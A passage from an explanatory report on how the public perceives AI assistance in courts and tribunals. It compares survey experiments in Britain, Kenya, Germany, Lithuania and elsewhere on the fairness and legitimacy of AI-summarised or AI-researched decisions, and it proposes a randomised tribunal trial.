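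The sizes of the two drops are hard to compare. Without AI, 57.9% of people in the first experiment thought the process ensured fairness, but only 23.3% did in the second, although both experiments concerned the same chamber. The stories may have led people to think about different things, or the two figures may count different degrees of agreement. But within each experiment, the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so it is reasonable to attribute the drop to the AI.

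The result is awkward for English courts, because summarising documents is one of the more modest uses of AI. Christopher McNall used AI this way in the tax tribunal and carefully explained how. Critics of court technology have worried much more about tools that recommend outcomes, yet people in the court experiments on hybrid procedures accepted such tools with very little human review.

### AI legal research in Kenya

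Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *The rule of law or the rule of robots?*, found no such drop in Kenya. They surveyed 2,246 people, representative of the population by age, gender and region. Each person read four short cases in which someone had broken a rule's wording but not its purpose, or the other way round.

In one case, to prevent injuries to shoppers, a rule forbids riding a bodaboda (a motorcycle or bicycle taxi) in a shopping mall. Martin sees a violent attack inside a mall and rides in to stop it. The court decides whether he broke the rule, "guided by legal research performed by" either a legal researcher or a special computer program. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

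The average rating was 3.51 with the human researcher and 3.49 with the program. The study could probably have detected a larger difference, because the same ratings showed a modest preference for decisions that followed a rule's purpose (3.59) over those that followed its wording (3.40). The researchers also calculated that the data were about 25 times more probable if the type of assistant made no difference than if it did. The only exception was a case about sleeping in a train station, in which people rated the program about 0.12 points lower.

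### Why Britain and Kenya might differ

The two studies differ in so many ways that country may not be the most important.

| | British tribunals | Kenyan courts |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Summarises documents or a hearing | Researches the law |
| What the other group reads about | The tribunal's ordinary process | Research by a person |
| What people rate | Several aspects of the process | Whether the decision is legitimate |
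| Effect of the AI | Large drop | Almost none |

The difference in what the two studies compared may matter most. In the Kenyan study, the judge never did the research, and the only thing that varied was whether a person or a program did it. The British study compared an AI summary with the ordinary process, in which readers probably imagined the judge reading the file herself. They may have objected to any summary, whoever wrote it. An experiment could settle this by adding a third group, which is told that a human clerk summarised the file. If fairness ratings fell just as far in that group, people would be objecting to the judge reading less rather than to AI.

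The task also differs. Nobody disputes what Martin did, so the program only has to help the court with a question of law. But a benefits claimant may worry that a summary of her file will leave out a doctor's letter or her own account of what she can't do on a bad day.

*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* uses milder wording than the British stories, which described AI assistance with the case itself. It mentions the program in half a sentence, as a "special computer program" that guides the court, and a reader could easily take this for a legal database. People may also answer differently when asked whether a decision is legitimate than when asked whether the process was fair. They can think a court had every right to decide and still dislike how it reached the decision.

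Disclosing the use of AI can by itself change what people think. Sargeant describes three experiments by Eike Schneiders and colleagues (2025), with 288 people in total, on legal advice written by a lawyer or by a language model. British participants were more willing to act on the model's advice when they didn't know the source, but the difference disappeared when they knew it. Similarly, a party might be content with a judgment until learning that it was AI-assisted. Courts that are open about using AI may therefore lose trust, which gives them an uncomfortable incentive to stay silent.

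**Prior trust in courts** is the explanation that depends most on the country. Kenya's courts had a backlog of about half a million cases, and someone who expects to wait years for a judge may compare AI with having no decision at all. In Britain, a person appealing a benefits decision is in dispute with the government and could see an official AI tool as the government's. Neither study tested these explanations.

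A German experiment offers some indirect evidence that public acceptance of AI can depend on what people think of their judges. Jonas Ludwig and colleagues (2024) surveyed 298 members of the public and 267 judges at Bavarian regional courts. Sargeant reports that when the researchers told participants about inequality in sentencing, members of the public became more willing to accept AI in sentencing decisions. Judges did not, perhaps because they already knew about the inequality, and they were much more sceptical of AI throughout.

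### The stage of the decision and the kind of case

People distinguish between uses of AI within a single case. A 2021 survey of fewer than 300 Lithuanians asked how much automation would give the fairest result at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. Respondents favoured a mixture of human and machine for gathering information, and less automation for the other stages. Those who worked in law were especially wary of automating the last stage, which includes writing up the decision. The researchers recruited people partly through Facebook groups and colleagues, so the results may not hold for Lithuanians in general.

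These answers roughly match Quebec's rules and the ranking of AI uses by how close they come to the outcome. They may also help explain the British results, because summarising a file involves some analysis.

People are most wary when AI decides the case. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites a representative survey in which Germans assessed 71 uses of AI. Respondents saw deciding legal cases as a high risk with only limited benefit to society.

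The evidence is mixed on whether the type of case matters. In 2022, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues found that people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, and that trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases. But the fairness gap in John Smith's three cases was about the same whether he had lost a refund or 15 years of his life. Watamura and colleagues also expected people to prefer a human adviser when a case called for sympathy, but they found no such preference among Japanese jurors.

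John's cases differed in their stakes and in how much moral judgment they required, but none involved a matter such as divorce or the care of a child. Emotion within a case may matter more than the size of the penalty. If so, people might resist AI less in a dispute over unpaid invoices than in one over which parent a child should live with, even if the tool were equally good at both.

### From seeming fair to accepting a loss

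Participants in these experiments rated a hybrid procedure as highly as a human one, but they were judging the procedure that John went through and had lost nothing themselves. Tyler's work links accepting a decision to seeing the procedure as fair, yet these ratings don't show whether people who lose their own case would accept a hybrid decision as often as a human one.

Yalcin and colleagues came a little closer to measuring behaviour by asking whether people would take a case to court. People were less willing if an algorithm would decide the case, although they expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper. However, the survey measured only whether people said they would start a case, not whether they would actually start one or accept losing it.

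Appeals are a better sign of whether people accept decisions. The rate of appeals did not rise in the districts of Pakistan where more judges had training in JudgeGPT. But if the parties did not know that their judges used a chatbot, its use could not have affected their willingness to accept a loss. Appeals also depend on money and legal advice. A company may appeal against a decision it considers fair because £15 million is at stake, and a benefits claimant may not appeal against one she considers outrageous.

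The trust people place in a court can differ from the trust it deserves. In the human-washing example, people would trust the court more than it deserved. The British respondents may have made the opposite mistake. If a good summary leaves the judge more time to read the documents that matter, the tribunal may deserve at least as much trust as before, although far fewer people think it fair.

Using a tool does not necessarily correct such mistakes. In a small American study by Margaret Hagan (2024), which Sargeant also describes, 15 adults used Google's Bard chatbot to respond to an imaginary eviction notice. Their average trust in the tool rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6. They did not notice that Bard had given them invented cases and referrals to organisations in the wrong jurisdiction. They trusted it more because its answers were clear and specific, but those qualities are weak evidence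 that an answer is right.

### People whose own cases are at stake

Nearly all of this evidence comes from asking people about hypothetical cases. Sargeant looked for studies of people in the UK whose own case had been through an AI-assisted process, and found none. Evaluators of real tools ask the officials who use them how much time the tools save, but rarely ask the people whose cases are affected.

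The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tested a tool that uses GPT-4 to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Its evaluation covered this tool and another that searches for information about applicants' home countries, and about 9% of outputs were reportedly inaccurate. The evaluation did not report how applicants experienced the process, and the pilot was too small to show whether errors were more common for some groups than others. An applicant who was shown her summary would quickly notice if it left out the reason she fled.

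A few studies include people with relevant experience. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found that people who had attended a bail hearing were less likely to consider it fair for a bail algorithm to use a defendant's juvenile record. Attending a hearing may have shown them what a juvenile record leaves out, or they may have known someone who had one. The carers in Meers and colleagues' study also knew the situation they were judging, since social workers assess carers' needs too, but the assessment they read about was imaginary.

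The best-known opinions of real litigants come from people who went to court over AI. Eric Loomis objected to a secret score, and T. Matthew Phillips was convinced that a machine had rejected his motions. Their complaints show what can trouble a losing party, but not how common such complaints are. Defendants who got bail because of a low score, or claimants who got their decisions six months early, have no reason to sue, so they leave no record of what they thought.

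A tribunal could find out what parties think of AI-assisted decisions by using AI summaries in a randomly chosen half of its cases and telling the parties. It would ask the parties in all its cases how fair the procedure was, once after the hearing and again after the decision, and record who appealed. The first answers would be more useful for judging the procedure, because the parties would not yet know whether they had won.
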